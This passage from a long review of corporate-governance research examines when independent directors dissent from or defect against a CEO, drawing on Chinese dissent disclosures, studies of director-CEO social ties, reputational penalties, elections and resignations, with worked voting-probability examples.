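If directors support a CEO because they feel indebted, their behaviour should change when the relationship ends. Ma and Khanna (2013), in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, looked for such a change at listed companies in China, where the law requires boards to disclose dissent. They studied independent directors' relationship with the board's chair, who is usually the most powerful person on a Chinese board. Their study is the closest available evidence on defection, which is when a director switches sides.

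Independent directors were more likely to dissent after the chair who had appointed them left. Dissent was also more common in what Ma and Khanna call the endgame, the 60 days before either the chair or the director left. Endgames made up 4% of independent directors' average tenure but contained 27% of all dissents, so dissent was roughly nine times as frequent per day in an endgame as at other times. Directors with foreign experience dissented more, but being an academic, accountant or lawyer made no clear difference.

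The published version, *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (2015), explains the pattern by reciprocity. A director who feels indebted to the chair for the seat supports the chair in return, and stops once the exchange breaks down. Fear of retaliation would produce some of the same results. Dissent is less risky when the director is about to leave and has no seat to lose, or when the chair is about to leave and has little time to retaliate. Rollie Warner, who challenged the CEO of American Express a few months before his own retirement, was in much the same position as the departing director.

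The finding about directors whose patron has gone is better evidence for gratitude, because their new chair can still punish them but they owe the new chair nothing. Still, they may not have become more independent. A new chair often brings new plans, and directors who vote against those plans may be defending the old chair's policies out of continued loyalty, even though their voting record would look like a switch.

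Cause and effect could also be reversed in the endgame result. A director who discovers something troubling might dissent and then resign over it, rather than dissent because they were already leaving. Yang, in *The Economics of Independent Director Exit and Voice*, studied Chinese directors after a new law sharply increased the penalties for failing to detect false accounts, and found that dissents over financial reporting often came shortly before resignations.

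Looking only at departures that nobody on the board chose could separate these explanations. In a summary of the research, Khanna and Ma note that the Communist Party regularly moves chairs of state-owned companies to other boards, and that independent directors must leave after six years. If dissent also rose before these scheduled departures, a quarrel would be a much less likely cause.

Few independent directors in China dissent, so even a ninefold increase leaves most departing directors silent. According to Ma and Khanna, those who did dissent tended to give mild, subjective reasons and seldom criticized management openly. Share prices still fell about 1% relative to expectations when companies announced a dissent, so investors seem to have inferred more serious problems than the directors stated. Dissenters also became more likely to drop out of the market for directorships, although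 Jiang and colleagues found that dissent eventually brought directors more board seats.

Khanna and Ma suspect that Chinese figures understate how often directors disagree, because a company that must publish dissents will try harder to settle disagreements before the vote. This would also make the timing of dissents harder to interpret. An outgoing chair may have less reason to negotiate, so an objection that would once have led to a quiet compromise might now reach a vote even if the director is no braver than before.

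Most of the proposals came from management, so the votes were also seldom about dismissing an executive. A director can object to a management plan without anyone else's support, but one who joins a coalition against a CEO has to rely on the other members not to back out.

If appointees elsewhere do respond to an approaching departure, their response could also make that departure more likely. On the later version of the seven-seat board, which has five appointees, a motion to dismiss the CEO had a 44% chance of passing. If the appointees came to believe that the CEO would lose the job, each might become 80% likely to vote for dismissal, the same as the one director who predates the CEO. The motion's chance of passing would then rise to 90%, although nobody had learned anything new about the CEO's performance.

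## Social ties between directors and the chief executive

A director who does not owe their seat to the CEO can still be the CEO's friend, classmate or former colleague. Neither co-option nor the stock-exchange definition of independence captures most of these ties. *The Puzzle of Independent Directors* (Tung, 2011) describes a 2003 case in which a Delaware court gave weight to them. The software company Oracle had asked two directors, both Stanford professors, to decide how to handle a shareholder lawsuit against other board members. One defendant was a Stanford professor who had taught one of the two directors. Another was Oracle's CEO, who had given Stanford millions of dollars. The court refused to treat the two directors as independent, although they would have qualified under some stock-exchange definitions.

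### Shared backgrounds at large American companies

Researchers comparing many boards can't examine each one as closely as a judge can, so they need a rule for identifying social ties from published biographies. In *It Pays to Have Friends*, Hwang and Kim (2009) looked for five things a director and a CEO might have in common: university, military service, region of birth, academic discipline and industry. They collected the data by hand for the Fortune 100, a list of the largest US companies, for the years 1996 to 2005.

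According to Tung, a shared university counted as a tie only if the two people were born within three years of each other. A director needed two ties to count as "socially dependent" on the CEO. One of these could be indirect, through another director who had two things in common with each of them.

By the usual test, 87% of the boards had a majority of independent directors. The share fell to 62% when socially dependent directors were not counted as independent. At the healthcare company Cardinal Health in 2000, ten of the 13 directors were independent by the usual test and five by the stricter one. One of the directors who failed the stricter test came from the CEO's home town, had attended the same university and had given the CEO's son a job.

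The evidence on dismissal is less clear. Tung reports that a change of CEO was 3.7% less likely under socially dependent boards. Hwang and Kim report in their abstract that turnover also depended less on performance under these boards, but Tung notes that this difference was not statistically significant. The study's evidence that these boards tolerate poor performance is therefore weaker than its evidence that they change CEOs less often.

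Some of the ties are also very broad. If each director had a 20% chance of matching the CEO on each of the five traits, independently, 26% of directors would match on at least two by luck. Many of the "dependent" directors may hardly know the CEO. If so, the study probably understates the effect of real friendship.

Tung points out that Hwang and Kim did not control for the share of outside directors appointed after the CEO took office, so part of the effect they attribute to social ties could be due to appointment under that CEO. Socially dependent directors became more common as a CEO's tenure lengthened, which suggests that CEOs chose some of them.

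### Elite networks in France

Social ties are easier to identify in France, where much of the business elite comes from a few highly selective colleges, the *grandes écoles*. Bang Dang Nguyen built a dataset from *Le guide des états majors*, which contains biographies of the CEOs and directors of major French companies (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2012). In *Does the Rolodex Matter?*, Nguyen (2012) treated a CEO and a director as tied if they belonged to the same social network.

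CEOs with ties to several of their directors were less likely to lose their jobs over poor performance. According to IEDP's *Corporate Governance and the Old Boys' Network*, a summary of the research, CEOs without such ties were almost three times as likely to be dismissed for equally poor results. If an unconnected CEO had a 15% chance of dismissal after a terrible year, a connected one would have slightly more than a 5% chance.

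Nguyen's finding is the most direct evidence that social ties protect CEOs whose companies do badly. It held after allowing for CEOs' ability and for what connected directors privately knew, though both are hard to measure. In such a small elite, directors who know the CEO often know each other too, which makes it hard to separate loyalty to the CEO from the cohesion of the whole board.

Nguyen also followed CEOs after they lost their jobs. Only 62% found another job, and those with social connections were more likely to find a new and better one. Ties could therefore make a dismissal less painful as well as less likely, and a director who is fond of the CEO may find it easier to vote for dismissal if the CEO is likely to find work.

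CEOs also seem to favour friends when they alone decide whether to dismiss a subordinate. Obermann found that division managers with a school, work or social tie to the CEO were about 40% less likely to leave in ways that looked involuntary. A division's performance strongly predicted departures among managers without such ties, but not among those with them. A CEO does not need a coalition to remove a division manager, so coordination problems cannot explain this result.

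### What happens when a friend leaves the board

Boards with many of the CEO's friends may differ from other boards in ways that also affect how they treat the CEO. Fracassi and Tate (2012), in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, therefore looked for ties that ended for reasons unrelated to the company. Their data covered 2,083 companies from the S&P 1500 between 2000 and 2007. They counted four kinds of tie between a director and the CEO:

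- both currently serve at another company, usually as directors
- both served at the same other company in the past
- both attended the same school and graduated within a year of each other
- both are officers or directors of the same club, charity or similar organization

About 16% of outside directors had at least one tie to the CEO in a given year. Past jobs and outside organizations accounted for most ties, and schools for very few. The share was much higher on some boards. At Citi in 2001, 56% of directors had a tie to the CEO, Sandy Weill. The overall share stayed roughly constant over the sample period, even as new rules made boards formally more independent.

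Companies with more tied directors were worth less relative to their assets, but weak companies might choose different directors in the first place. Fracassi and Tate therefore studied independent directors who died, or who retired at or after their company's mandatory retirement age. There were 967 such departures, 151 of them by directors with ties to the CEO. The other 816 indicate what usually happens when a director leaves, so the effect of ending a tie is

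effect = change in value after a tied director leaves − change in value after an untied director leaves

The logarithm of Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to its book assets, rose by 0.104 after tied directors left and by 0.033 after others did. The ratio therefore rose about 7% more after tied directors left, although this difference falls just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. Most of the gain came at companies whose charters and state laws gave shareholders weak rights.

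The method assumes that the company's results do not affect when directors leave. This is plausible for deaths, but some directors stay past the retirement age and might time their exit. In the *Internet Appendix for External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, Fracassi and Tate found no sign that performance predicted retirements. The estimate from deaths alone was similar, at 0.057, but not statistically significant because only 17 tied directors had died.

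Fracassi and Tate measured company value and acquisitions, not whether boards became more willing to dismiss the CEO. They found that takeover bids by companies with more directors tied to the CEO cost the bidders' shareholders $473 million on average. They estimate that failing to stop roughly one extra bad acquisition would explain why companies with more ties are worth less. The whole gain from having fewer ties could therefore come from directors blocking bad deals, without any dismissals.

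Their method would also be hard to use for studying dismissal. At the rate in Gentry and colleagues' data, about 3.6% a year, 151 companies would dismiss five or six CEOs in the year after a tied director left. Even if the director's departure doubled a CEO's risk of dismissal, there would be only five or six more dismissals, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

### What a CEO tells a friendly board

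Friendship can also make directors better informed. In a 1999 survey study, James Westphal found that outside directors tended to give more advice when they had friendly ties with the CEO.

The economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira proposed in a 2007 model of friendly boards that a CEO who expects outside directors to interfere will tell them less, because the information directors need to give advice also helps them interfere.

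A simplified example shows how a friendly board can intervene more often than a strict one. Suppose a CEO's favourite project is in trouble. The directors' advice would be worth 10 to the CEO, in arbitrary units, and losing control of the project would be a loss of 40. A strict board that heard about the trouble would take control half the time, an expected loss of 20. That is more than the advice is worth, so the CEO says nothing and the board never intervenes. A friendly board would take control only 20% of the time, an expected loss of 8, so the CEO asks for advice and the board intervenes in one case out of five.

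In the Adams and Ferreira model, directors step in to control a decision rather than to replace the CEO. If the reasoning extends to dismissal, a friendly board might dismiss a CEO more often because of information only it has, but respond less to a falling share price. Studies that measure performance by share prices or published accounts would detect only the weaker response.

Ties seem to do less damage where a CEO needs more advice. Fan, Boateng and colleagues studied 1,696 listed US companies from 2000 to 2014 in *Board-CEO friendship ties and firm value* (2019). They counted a shared education or membership of the same social organization as friendship. Companies with more of these ties were worth less on average. The loss was smaller at companies that were large, diversified or heavily invested in research, and greater where the CEO also chaired the board or had served for a long time.

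Fan and colleagues found that professional ties did no such harm. This is hard to reconcile with Fracassi and Tate's appendix, in which past jobs were the main source of the effect once they left out clubs and charities. The two studies cover different years, and Fan and colleagues excluded financial companies and utilities, but neither difference clearly explains the disagreement. It is unclear whether a former colleague on the board is as much of a concern as a friend from a charity.

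A director who has known the CEO for years may also be a better judge of the CEO's ability. UNSW BusinessThink's *Boardroom connections* describes research on companies that hired a CEO who already had ties to the board. In continental Europe, where companies disclose less about their executives, those that hired connected CEOs outperformed those that hired unconnected ones. Where a candidate's record was public, a director's personal knowledge added little. In Brazil, India and South Africa, ties made no measurable difference.

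If knowing a former colleague helps a board make a better hire, it might also help the board decide whether to keep that person after a bad year. A director who votes against dismissing a friend may be biased, well informed or both, and the vote alone is not enough to tell which.

### How closeness can turn into opposition

Being close to a CEO can also breed hostility, especially in people who have worked to win the CEO's favour. *Those Closest Wield the Sharpest Knife* (Keeves, Westphal and McDonald, 2017) studied ingratiation, which includes flattering someone and agreeing with their opinions to please them. It surveyed CEOs and other top managers at large and medium-sized US public companies. According to Quartz, the data covered 3,895 relationships between a CEO and a manager over three years.

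Managers who ingratiated themselves more with the CEO came to resent the CEO more. Keeves told Quartz that flattery usually involves exaggeration and submission, and that most people would rather succeed on merit. According to INSEAD Knowledge, flatterers become unhappy with their own behaviour and blame the person they flattered. The resentment was stronger when a white male manager had flattered a CEO who was a woman or belonged to a racial minority.

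The researchers also surveyed up to four journalists who had spoken to each executive. Resentful executives were more likely to undermine the CEO by criticizing the CEO to journalists. Chief Executive's *CEOs Beware* reports that a two-point increase in resentment doubled the chance of criticism. Surveying journalists strengthens the study because few executives would admit to such criticism themselves.

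However, talking to a reporter is much safer than joining a coalition, because a manager can do it anonymously and without allies. The study also covered managers rather than outside directors, and it did not measure votes or dismissals. Its main implication for dismissal is that a board cannot assume the executives who praise the CEO most will defend the CEO in a crisis. Directors who ask those executives in private may hear something quite different from what the executives say in front of the CEO.

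Flattery can also endanger a CEO even when it is sincere or the flatterer never becomes resentful. Park, Westphal and Stern (2011), in *Set up for a Fall*, surveyed US CEOs, managers and directors between 2001 and 2007. CEOs with high social status, such as those with elite degrees and seats on prestigious boards, attracted more flattery and agreement. CEOs who received more of it became more overconfident, rating their own judgment and leadership more highly than their peers did. They were then less likely to change strategy when their companies did badly.

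Further analysis by Park and colleagues suggests that poor performance then persisted, and that the CEO may eventually have become more likely to be dismissed. A CEO could therefore be safer in any one bad year but face more of them. For example, if loyal directors keep the risk of dismissal at 10% in each bad year, but their praise leads the CEO to stick with a failing strategy for four years, the total risk is about 34%. A CEO who faces a 20% risk but fixes the problem after one year is safer. A study of only the year after a fall in profits would make the first CEO look safer.

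### Dismissal as a contest between networks

Directors and CEOs also have connections beyond their own company. Petrou, Procopiou and colleagues (2025), in *The Boardroom Battleground*, treat dismissal as a contest in which each side draws power from its place in the wider network of directors and senior executives. They studied US companies in ExecuComp, a database of executives, from 2000 to 2018. They mainly measured centrality, which is how well connected a person is within that network.

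Boards whose directors were more central in their networks were more likely to dismiss the CEO. The effect was weaker when the directors' networks overlapped with the CEO's, especially if the overlap involved the most central directors. To illustrate with invented figures, the same increase in centrality might raise the dismissal rate by 35% if the directors and the CEO shared few contacts, but by only 10% if they shared many.

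The study used a Cox model, a form of event history analysis that estimates how much each factor multiplies the rate of dismissal. A simple version for this contest would be

rate of dismissal = baseline rate × exp(*aN* + *bV* + *cNV*)

where *N* is the directors' centrality and *V* is the overlap. Petrou and colleagues' result means that *a* is positive and *c* is negative, so each extra unit of overlap reduces the effect of centrality.

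One possible reason is that well-connected directors hear more about how the CEO compares with others and know more possible replacements. They may also have other board seats to fall back on. But if they and the CEO have many of the same contacts, much of what they hear may come from people who like the CEO, and a dismissal could damage more of their relationships.

The basic link between centrality and dismissal could also arise because prominent companies attract both well-connected directors and more press coverage, which makes their CEO dismissals easier for researchers to detect. It is less obvious why the link would then weaken when the directors and the CEO have contacts in common.

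### Which directors change sides

None of these studies recorded how individual directors voted on a CEO's dismissal. If boards with more of the CEO's friends dismiss CEOs less often, the friends may be voting to keep the CEO. The other directors may also be keeping quiet because they fear a friend will tell the CEO what they say.

In Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's model, this fear alone can keep directors from speaking honestly, even though the CEO's friend might be willing to vote for dismissal. Suppose that, in the earlier example with five directors besides the CEO, the friend's presence raises the chance of a leak from one in four to one in two. Directors then speak honestly only if the penalty for dissent is at most about 1.2 times the loss from a bad CEO, down from about 2.35 times.

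Fracassi and Tate suggest that a director with social ties to the CEO might support the CEO out of fear of losing valuable connections or out of trust. Directors who fear losing connections have less reason to stay loyal once the CEO looks certain to go, so they might switch late and all at once. Those who trust the CEO may hold out even then, but could turn quickly if they learn that the CEO has lied to them.

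The closest evidence about individual directors concerns their ties to other companies. *Interlocked Benchmarking* (2025) found that directors who sit on several boards judge a CEO against the other companies in their network. These comparisons predicted both directors' attendance at board meetings and forced CEO turnover, after allowing for the company's own performance. The attendance result also held among directors of the same company in the same year.

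The comparison seems a poor guide to whom to dismiss, because these dismissals tended to precede worse performance and downgrades by stock analysts. It might still help identify which directors will lose patience first, though missing a meeting is very different from voting against the CEO.

Directors' social ties to the CEO help to predict how often boards dismiss a CEO after poor results, but so far not which directors will defect. China's disclosure records would allow a better test of whether the CEO's friends are the last to defect.

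## Reputation and career fears

Directors care about their standing outside the company as well as their friendships inside it. Most have other jobs, and many would like seats on more boards. How they treat a chief executive can affect what other executives, shareholders and regulators think of them. Executives may be wary of a director who helped to remove one of their peers, while shareholders may be warier of one who did nothing as a company declined.

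### Shunned on other boards

Directors can suffer for standing up to managers even when they succeed. In *Keeping Directors In Line*, Westphal and Khanna (2003) studied what they call social distancing, an informal punishment in which board members keep their distance from a colleague. They surveyed directors and CEOs at large US companies in the Forbes 500 and combined the answers with records of which directors had taken part in four kinds of governance reform that gave boards more control over management.

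Directors who took part in these reforms experienced more distancing on the other boards where they served, at companies the reforms had not touched. Those of low or medium status in the business elite suffered most. Directors who had recently experienced distancing, directly or indirectly, were less likely to take part in such reforms afterwards, so the punishment seems to have worked.

In Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's model, a director pays the cost of dissent, C, only if the CEO survives. Shunning on other boards hurts even if the CEO goes. Suppose that voting to dismiss costs a director S in this way whatever the result, and that the director has nothing else to fear. In the earlier example of a five-member board, where the director is certain that the CEO is bad and a replacement would be good, voting to dismiss is worthwhile only if

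S/G < P(exactly two of the other three directors vote to dismiss)

where G is the loss from keeping a bad CEO. If each of the three has a 60% chance of voting to dismiss, the limit is 0.43. At 80% it falls to 0.38, and at 95% to 0.14. When directors feared only the CEO's revenge, confidence in their colleagues made them bolder. Here it tempts them to leave the job to others.

This reasoning applies only if people on other boards know how each director voted, and they often don't. If they blame everyone who was on the board, a director cannot escape blame by voting to keep the CEO, and has some reason to hope that the motion fails.

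The evidence comes partly from directors' and CEOs' own accounts. A director who pushes through reforms may also be abrasive on every board. The reforms threatened managers in general, whereas other executives might be more willing to forgive the removal of one CEO who had clearly failed.

Social distancing also depends on directors who sit on several boards, and the best-connected of them have largely disappeared. In *Who Killed the Inner Circle?*, Chu and Davis followed more than 27,000 directors on almost 2,500 US boards from 1997 to 2010. For most of the 20th century, a few dozen people, whom sociologists called the inner circle, each sat on many large companies' boards. More than 90 directors had five or more major seats in 1974, and at least 75 had five in 1994. By 2012 only Shirley Ann Jackson, the president of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, sat on five S&P 500 boards.

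A director on *n* boards links *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of companies, so directors with many seats held the network together. Vernon Jordan, who sat on nine boards for much of the 1980s and 1990s, created 36 links, whereas a director on two boards creates one. After the scandals at Enron and WorldCom in the early 2000s, many investors and companies began to see holding many directorships as a sign of inattention. In 2004 Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote, began recommending that they withhold votes from directors with more than six seats. Fewer than ten people were over that limit, but Chu and Davis found that well-connected directors in general had lost their advantage in winning new seats.

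The threat that Westphal and Khanna described has probably weakened, because a director with only one seat has no other board to be shunned on, and news of a boardroom revolt now reaches fewer boards through shared members. However, the inner circle presumably included many of the high-status directors who suffered least from distancing, so boards may also have lost some of the people who had the least to fear from offending a CEO. Chu and Davis concluded that three classic findings about the old network no longer held, but they did not re-examine social distancing.

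### Who votes no in China

Where dissent is public, it can help a director's career. Jiang and colleagues later extended their Chinese data to 2012 and found 859 proposals that at least one independent director had declined to support. They counted abstentions as dissent, because a proposal needs a majority of votes in favour to pass.

Jiang and colleagues compared directors who voted on the same proposal. These directors faced the same company, managers and plan on the same day, so none of those can explain why one voted no and another yes. Comparing dissenters with all other directors would have been misleading. For example, if badly run companies choose older directors and also make more dubious proposals, older directors might dissent more often than younger ones even if they are less likely to object to any given proposal.

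The method needs a split vote, which left 721 proposals and 2,623 individual votes, 34% of them dissents.

| Compared with colleagues voting on the same proposal | Difference in the chance of dissent |
|---|---|
| A director ten years older | 2.8 percentage points lower |
| A director in a first term | about 5 points lower |
| A director with one standard deviation more press mentions | about 4 points higher |
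| A director with one standard deviation more directorships | 2.5 to 4.1 points higher |

The press mentions exclude critical ones, so they are a rough measure of a good reputation. Age mattered mainly among directors whom the main newspapers had mentioned. For them, being ten years older lowered the chance of dissent by 22.5 percentage points, from an average of 45.6%. Lawyers were the most likely to dissent, and the heads of other companies were the least likely.

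Independent directors in China can serve at most two three-year terms, and they usually need management's goodwill to get the second. Of the directors who dissented, 44.6% were reappointed, compared with 55.6% of those who did not. This fits Ma and Khanna's finding that directors dissented more after the chair who appointed them had left. But when Jiang and colleagues compared directors across companies, those in their first term seemed slightly more likely to dissent. They suggest that managers hold back dubious proposals when they expect directors to object, which hides first-term directors' reluctance to dissent unless the directors being compared are voting on the same proposal.

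In the same comparison, directors with a social tie to the chair, the CEO or the ultimate owner were less likely to dissent than their colleagues. This only partly answers whether a CEO's friends are slower to turn against the CEO, because the data don't show whether those directors would have done so later, and the comparison excludes boards on which nobody ever dissents. It also can't rule out that some directors knew more than others, although industry experience did not explain the difference between first and second terms.

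About 10.7% of dissenting directors left the board before their term ended, compared with 7.1% of their colleagues. They did not leave their other boards any faster, so they do not seem to have been retiring from directorships in general. Over the next three years, they gained an average of 0.15 more seats at other companies than colleagues who had served on the same board. For a first-term director, the lower chance of reappointment amounts to losing about 0.11 of a seat, so the gains and losses nearly cancel out.

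The new seats also went mainly to little-known directors. Well-regarded directors dissented more but did not measurably gain seats, so the hope of new appointments does not explain their votes well. They may have been protecting their existing reputations, and they were also less likely to lose their current seats.

Protection from regulators is a more convincing reward for dissent. At companies that regulators had sanctioned, 43.9% of independent directors were also penalized. Having dissented reduced that risk to about 31%. One director's dissent also seemed to protect the rest of the board, although that estimate is less certain. A director who expects a colleague to object may therefore stay quiet.

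This kind of protection helps explain the lone dissenters who did not fit the coordination models. About 92% of the contested proposals passed anyway, but a director could benefit from having objected in public. An American director who tries and fails to remove a CEO still suffers the consequences of dissent, usually with no public record of it to show shareholders or another board.

### Fear of the regulator

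Chinese law gives directors an unusually direct reason to dissent, because it holds them responsible for the consequences of any proposal the board passes unless clear evidence shows that they objected. *Directors' Incentives from Potential Regulatory Penalties* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tests whether the risk of punishment changes how directors vote.

The rules apply to every listed company, so comparing companies would reveal little. The researchers instead looked for directors who had reason to take the risk more seriously because they knew someone the regulator had fined or banned. Suppose Director P is fined for negligence at company G and also sits on the board of company Y with Director T. T had no role at G but now knows someone who has been punished. The researchers would compare T's votes at a third company, J, with those of colleagues there who did not know P.

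The data covered 3,728 companies between 2004 and 2019, including 974 directors with a connection to a director who was penalized. After the penalty, these directors became twice as likely to dissent as colleagues on the same board without such a connection. The two groups had voted alike beforehand. The difference lasted for several years and was larger when the two connected directors had the same professional background or gender.

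Even so, dissent remained very rare. Across all the companies, independent directors dissented in about one of every 800 votes, so doubling that rate would give one in 400. The penalties were serious. The average fine, about $24,000, equaled two or three years of a director's pay, and penalized directors lost about half of their independent directorships.

Fear of penalties would probably make directors act sooner against a CEO suspected of false accounting than against a merely mediocre one, because keeping a mediocre CEO is not an offence. It would have less effect in the United States, where, Jiang and colleagues note, the securities regulator rarely takes action against outside directors.

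### What a dismissal does to the directors

Finance scholars have usually treated the dismissal of a failing CEO as evidence of a good board. If shareholders agree, directors who dismiss a failing CEO should improve their reputations. But shareholders might also ask why the board chose that person or waited so long.

Ward, Bishop and Sonnenfeld (1999), in *Pyrrhic victories*, counted how many directors left boards in the two years after a change of CEO. The companies were among the thousand largest listed in the US between 1988 and 1992, according to Ward's shorter account, *The cost to the board of ousting the CEO*. Where the CEO did not change, 11% of directors left. The figure was 22% after a routine retirement and 25% after a forced exit that did not suggest the board had failed in its duties. After a forced exit that did suggest such a failure, it was 41%, or between three and four members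 of a nine-member board.

Forcing out a CEO therefore seems to have done directors little additional harm unless the board had also failed. But the figures do not show whether the directors who left had organized the dismissal or were the old CEO's friends. A company in serious trouble might also have replaced much of its board even if it had kept its CEO.

Von Meyerinck, Romer and Schmid (2023), in *CEO Turnover and Director Reputation*, dealt with the second problem by looking at director elections at other companies. Many directors who dismiss a CEO also sit on the board of another company, whose shareholders vote on whether to re-elect them. Whatever went wrong under the dismissed CEO should have had little effect on that other company. The researchers compared 607 such elections, following 206 forced CEO exits from S&P 1500 companies between 2003 and 2017, with almost 88,000 others.

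The share of votes withheld from or cast against these directors rose by 1.20 percentage points more than for other directors in the same industry and year. The average share was 6.1%, so the increase was about a fifth. The effect was more than twice that of a company correcting its accounts and half that of a bankruptcy. The sudden death of a CEO, which also takes up directors' time, had no such effect. Nor did shareholders punish directors who joined the first company only after the dismissal. The increase came mainly where institutional investors, such as fund managers, held above-average stakes in both companies, so many of the shareholders who reacted also owned shares in the company that had dismissed its CEO.

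Shareholders might have been reacting to the poor results that led to the dismissal, not to the dismissal itself. To check this, the researchers matched each company with one that, judging by its results and other features, was as likely to dismiss its CEO but did not. The increase was almost the same in this comparison. Directors who retained a struggling CEO thus kept more of their support on other boards than directors who dismissed one.

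The increase was concentrated in cases that suggested a failure by the board:

- the dismissal followed poor performance
- the CEO had been in the job for between three and 13 years
- the director had joined the board under that CEO, or sat on its nominating or compensation committee
- the company had no permanent successor to announce

In the last of these cases, the increase was about twice as large as when the company immediately named a permanent successor. Directors who had helped appoint the CEO but left the board before the dismissal lost no support. The researchers found no group of directors that clearly gained support.

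Some of the kinds of dismissal after which directors seemed to escape punishment were very rare. Only about 25 of the 206 dismissals did not follow poor performance, and about four came after the CEO's 13th year. The study is therefore good evidence that directors lose support after a late dismissal, but weak evidence that they lose none after an early one.

If directors understand this, the longer they delay a dismissal, the more reason they may have to keep delaying. In a CEO's second year, they can admit a mistake with little damage to their reputations. By the sixth year, after several bad results, a dismissal draws attention to how long they waited. Directors who joined under the CEO have the most to lose, which may be another reason why boards with many such directors respond less to poor returns.

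Most directors lost little support. A fall from about 94% to 93% does not threaten anyone's seat. But the chance of losing at least 15% of the vote rose by about four percentage points, and such a result may be embarrassing enough to matter to other boards.

The evidence on directors' later careers is mixed. Von Meyerinck and colleagues found that directors involved in a dismissal were more likely to stop holding directorships altogether, while others eventually replaced lost seats with ones at smaller companies. They report that a 2000 study by Farrell and Whidbee found that outside directors often left the company after a dismissal, but those who stayed were more likely to gain seats elsewhere. Chicago Booth's *CEOs*, an article about another research project, reports that directors kept more of their seats after a change of CEO. The findings may differ partly because directors can choose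 to give up seats, whereas shareholders decide how to vote.

### When re-election is near

Evidence suggests that boards become less cautious about dismissing a chief executive as director elections approach, even though shareholders might punish directors for a dismissal. For *Do Director Elections Matter?*, Fos, Li and Tsoutsoura (2018) collected the election dates of more than 30,000 directors between 2001 and 2010. Some US companies elect every director each year, while others elect about a third of the board at a time for three-year terms. The researchers averaged the time until each director's next election across all of that person's boards, so a director facing one election in a year and another in three years would have an average of two years.

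*Do Director Elections Matter?* found that the closer a board's directors were to their next elections, the more sensitive CEO turnover was to performance. According to a summary of the same title on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, a change of one standard deviation in the time to election altered this sensitivity by 15%. If the gap in dismissal rates between the worst and best performers were four percentage points, for example, a 15% increase would raise it to 4.6. The election dates of the chair and nominating committee members mattered more than those of other directors.

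A company that holds elections every year may treat its CEO differently for other reasons. The researchers therefore repeated the test using only the elections that its directors faced at other companies, because the timing of those elections should be unrelated to how the company treats its CEO. They found much the same result, which is good evidence that elections themselves make directors respond more to performance.

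This is hard to reconcile with the finding that shareholders at other companies withdraw support from directors after a dismissal. Directors may not expect that reaction, or may care more about the vote at the struggling company, which von Meyerinck and colleagues left out. The two results also measure different things. Boards close to an election could dismiss more failing CEOs and fewer successful ones without dismissing more CEOs overall.

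Shareholders can also threaten directors who do nothing. *Investor Perceptions of Board Performance* found that companies whose directors received fewer votes in uncontested elections were later more likely to change both their CEO and their directors. *Consequences to Directors of Shareholder Activism* (Gow, Shin and Srinivasan, 2016) found that directors were almost twice as likely to leave after an activist investor targeted their company, even if the activist never ran rival candidates. A director who expects such a campaign may see more danger in keeping the CEO than in joining a coalition to remove them. But both patterns could partly reflect weak company performance, which attracts protest votes and activists and also leads to changes in leadership.

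### Leaving without saying why

A director who has lost faith in the CEO can also resign. This avoids a confrontation, and a director who says nothing in public can probably keep a reputation as an easy colleague. Mondaq's *SEC Staff Comments on Director Resignation Form 8-K Timeliness* explains that a US company must report a resignation over a disagreement under a different heading from other departures, so anyone can count these resignations.

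*The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) reports that only four of the 3,825 director resignations disclosed by S&P 500 companies between 2016 and 2024, about 0.1%, mentioned a disagreement with the company. Many of the filings were just one or two sentences long, although the same companies often wrote at length about directors when they joined.

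Most directors probably leave for ordinary reasons such as age or another job, so the figure does not show how many had quarrelled with the CEO. But if even 5% had, that would be about 190 directors, nearly all of whom left without a public explanation. *The Sound of Silence* (2024), the full paper, also examines cases where the company's filings did not mention a disagreement despite strong evidence of one. Its proposals include changing the disclosure form and enforcing the existing rules.

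A quiet resignation by a director who opposes the CEO can protect the CEO. Suppose a nine-member board needs five votes for dismissal and the CEO votes to stay. One director is certain to vote for dismissal, and each of the other seven independently has a 60% chance of doing so. The motion has a 71% chance of passing. If the certain opponent resigns and the seat stays empty, the motion still needs five votes but can get them only from the other seven directors, so its chance of passing falls to 42%.

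On a board of eight, the same resignation would make no difference to the vote, because the number of votes needed would also fall, from five to four. Either way, the remaining doubters lose someone they might have confided in. They may never learn that the director shared their view, so resignations can prolong pluralistic ignorance.

Resigning can put pressure on a CEO if several directors leave together and explain why, as happened at the genetic-testing company 23andMe. But organizing a joint resignation takes almost as much trust as organizing a vote to dismiss the CEO, since a director who resigns first may find that nobody follows.

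### Who might hold firm, switch or leave

None of these researchers followed individual directors through a vote on the CEO's future, so the table applies each finding to a situation they did not observe directly.

| Evidence | Directors likely to stay behind the CEO | Directors likely to turn against the CEO | Directors likely to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shunning on other boards (Westphal and Khanna) | Those of low or medium status with seats elsewhere | Those of high status, and perhaps those with no other seat | No clear prediction |
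| Votes on the same proposal (Jiang and colleagues) | Older directors, those in a first term, heads of other companies and friends of management | Younger directors with good reputations, those in a final term and lawyers | Little-known directors who have dissented |
| Penalties for negligence (Ding and colleagues) | Those who see no legal risk in staying quiet | Those who know a director whom regulators have punished | No clear prediction |
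| Shareholder votes after a dismissal (von Meyerinck and colleagues) | Those who joined under a CEO who has been failing for years | Those who can still act early in the CEO's tenure | Some of those who took part in a dismissal |
| Departures after a change of CEO (Ward and colleagues) | Those on a board that has already failed to act | Those whom nobody could blame for the company's troubles | About four in ten within two years, if the dismissal exposes a failure by the board |
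| Approaching elections (Fos and colleagues) | Those whose elections are years away | Those who face election soon while results are poor, especially the chair and nominating committee | No clear prediction |
| Reasons given for resigning (*The Sound of Silence*) | No clear prediction | Very few in public | Doubters who want to avoid a fight |

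## Who can overturn a board's decision

A board's decision to dismiss the chief executive may not last. Shareholders can replace the directors, investors can refuse to put in more money, employees can threaten to leave, and a government can pressure a company that needs its permission to sell. The chance of a reversal also affects the vote, because a returning CEO can punish everyone who voted for dismissal. In the worked example of a five-member board, a director who thought each colleague 60% likely to vote for dismissal would join them as long as the penalty for dissent was below 1.23 times the loss from a bad CEO. An even chance that the CEO will return within days lowers that limit to 0.32.

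### Holders who can replace the directors

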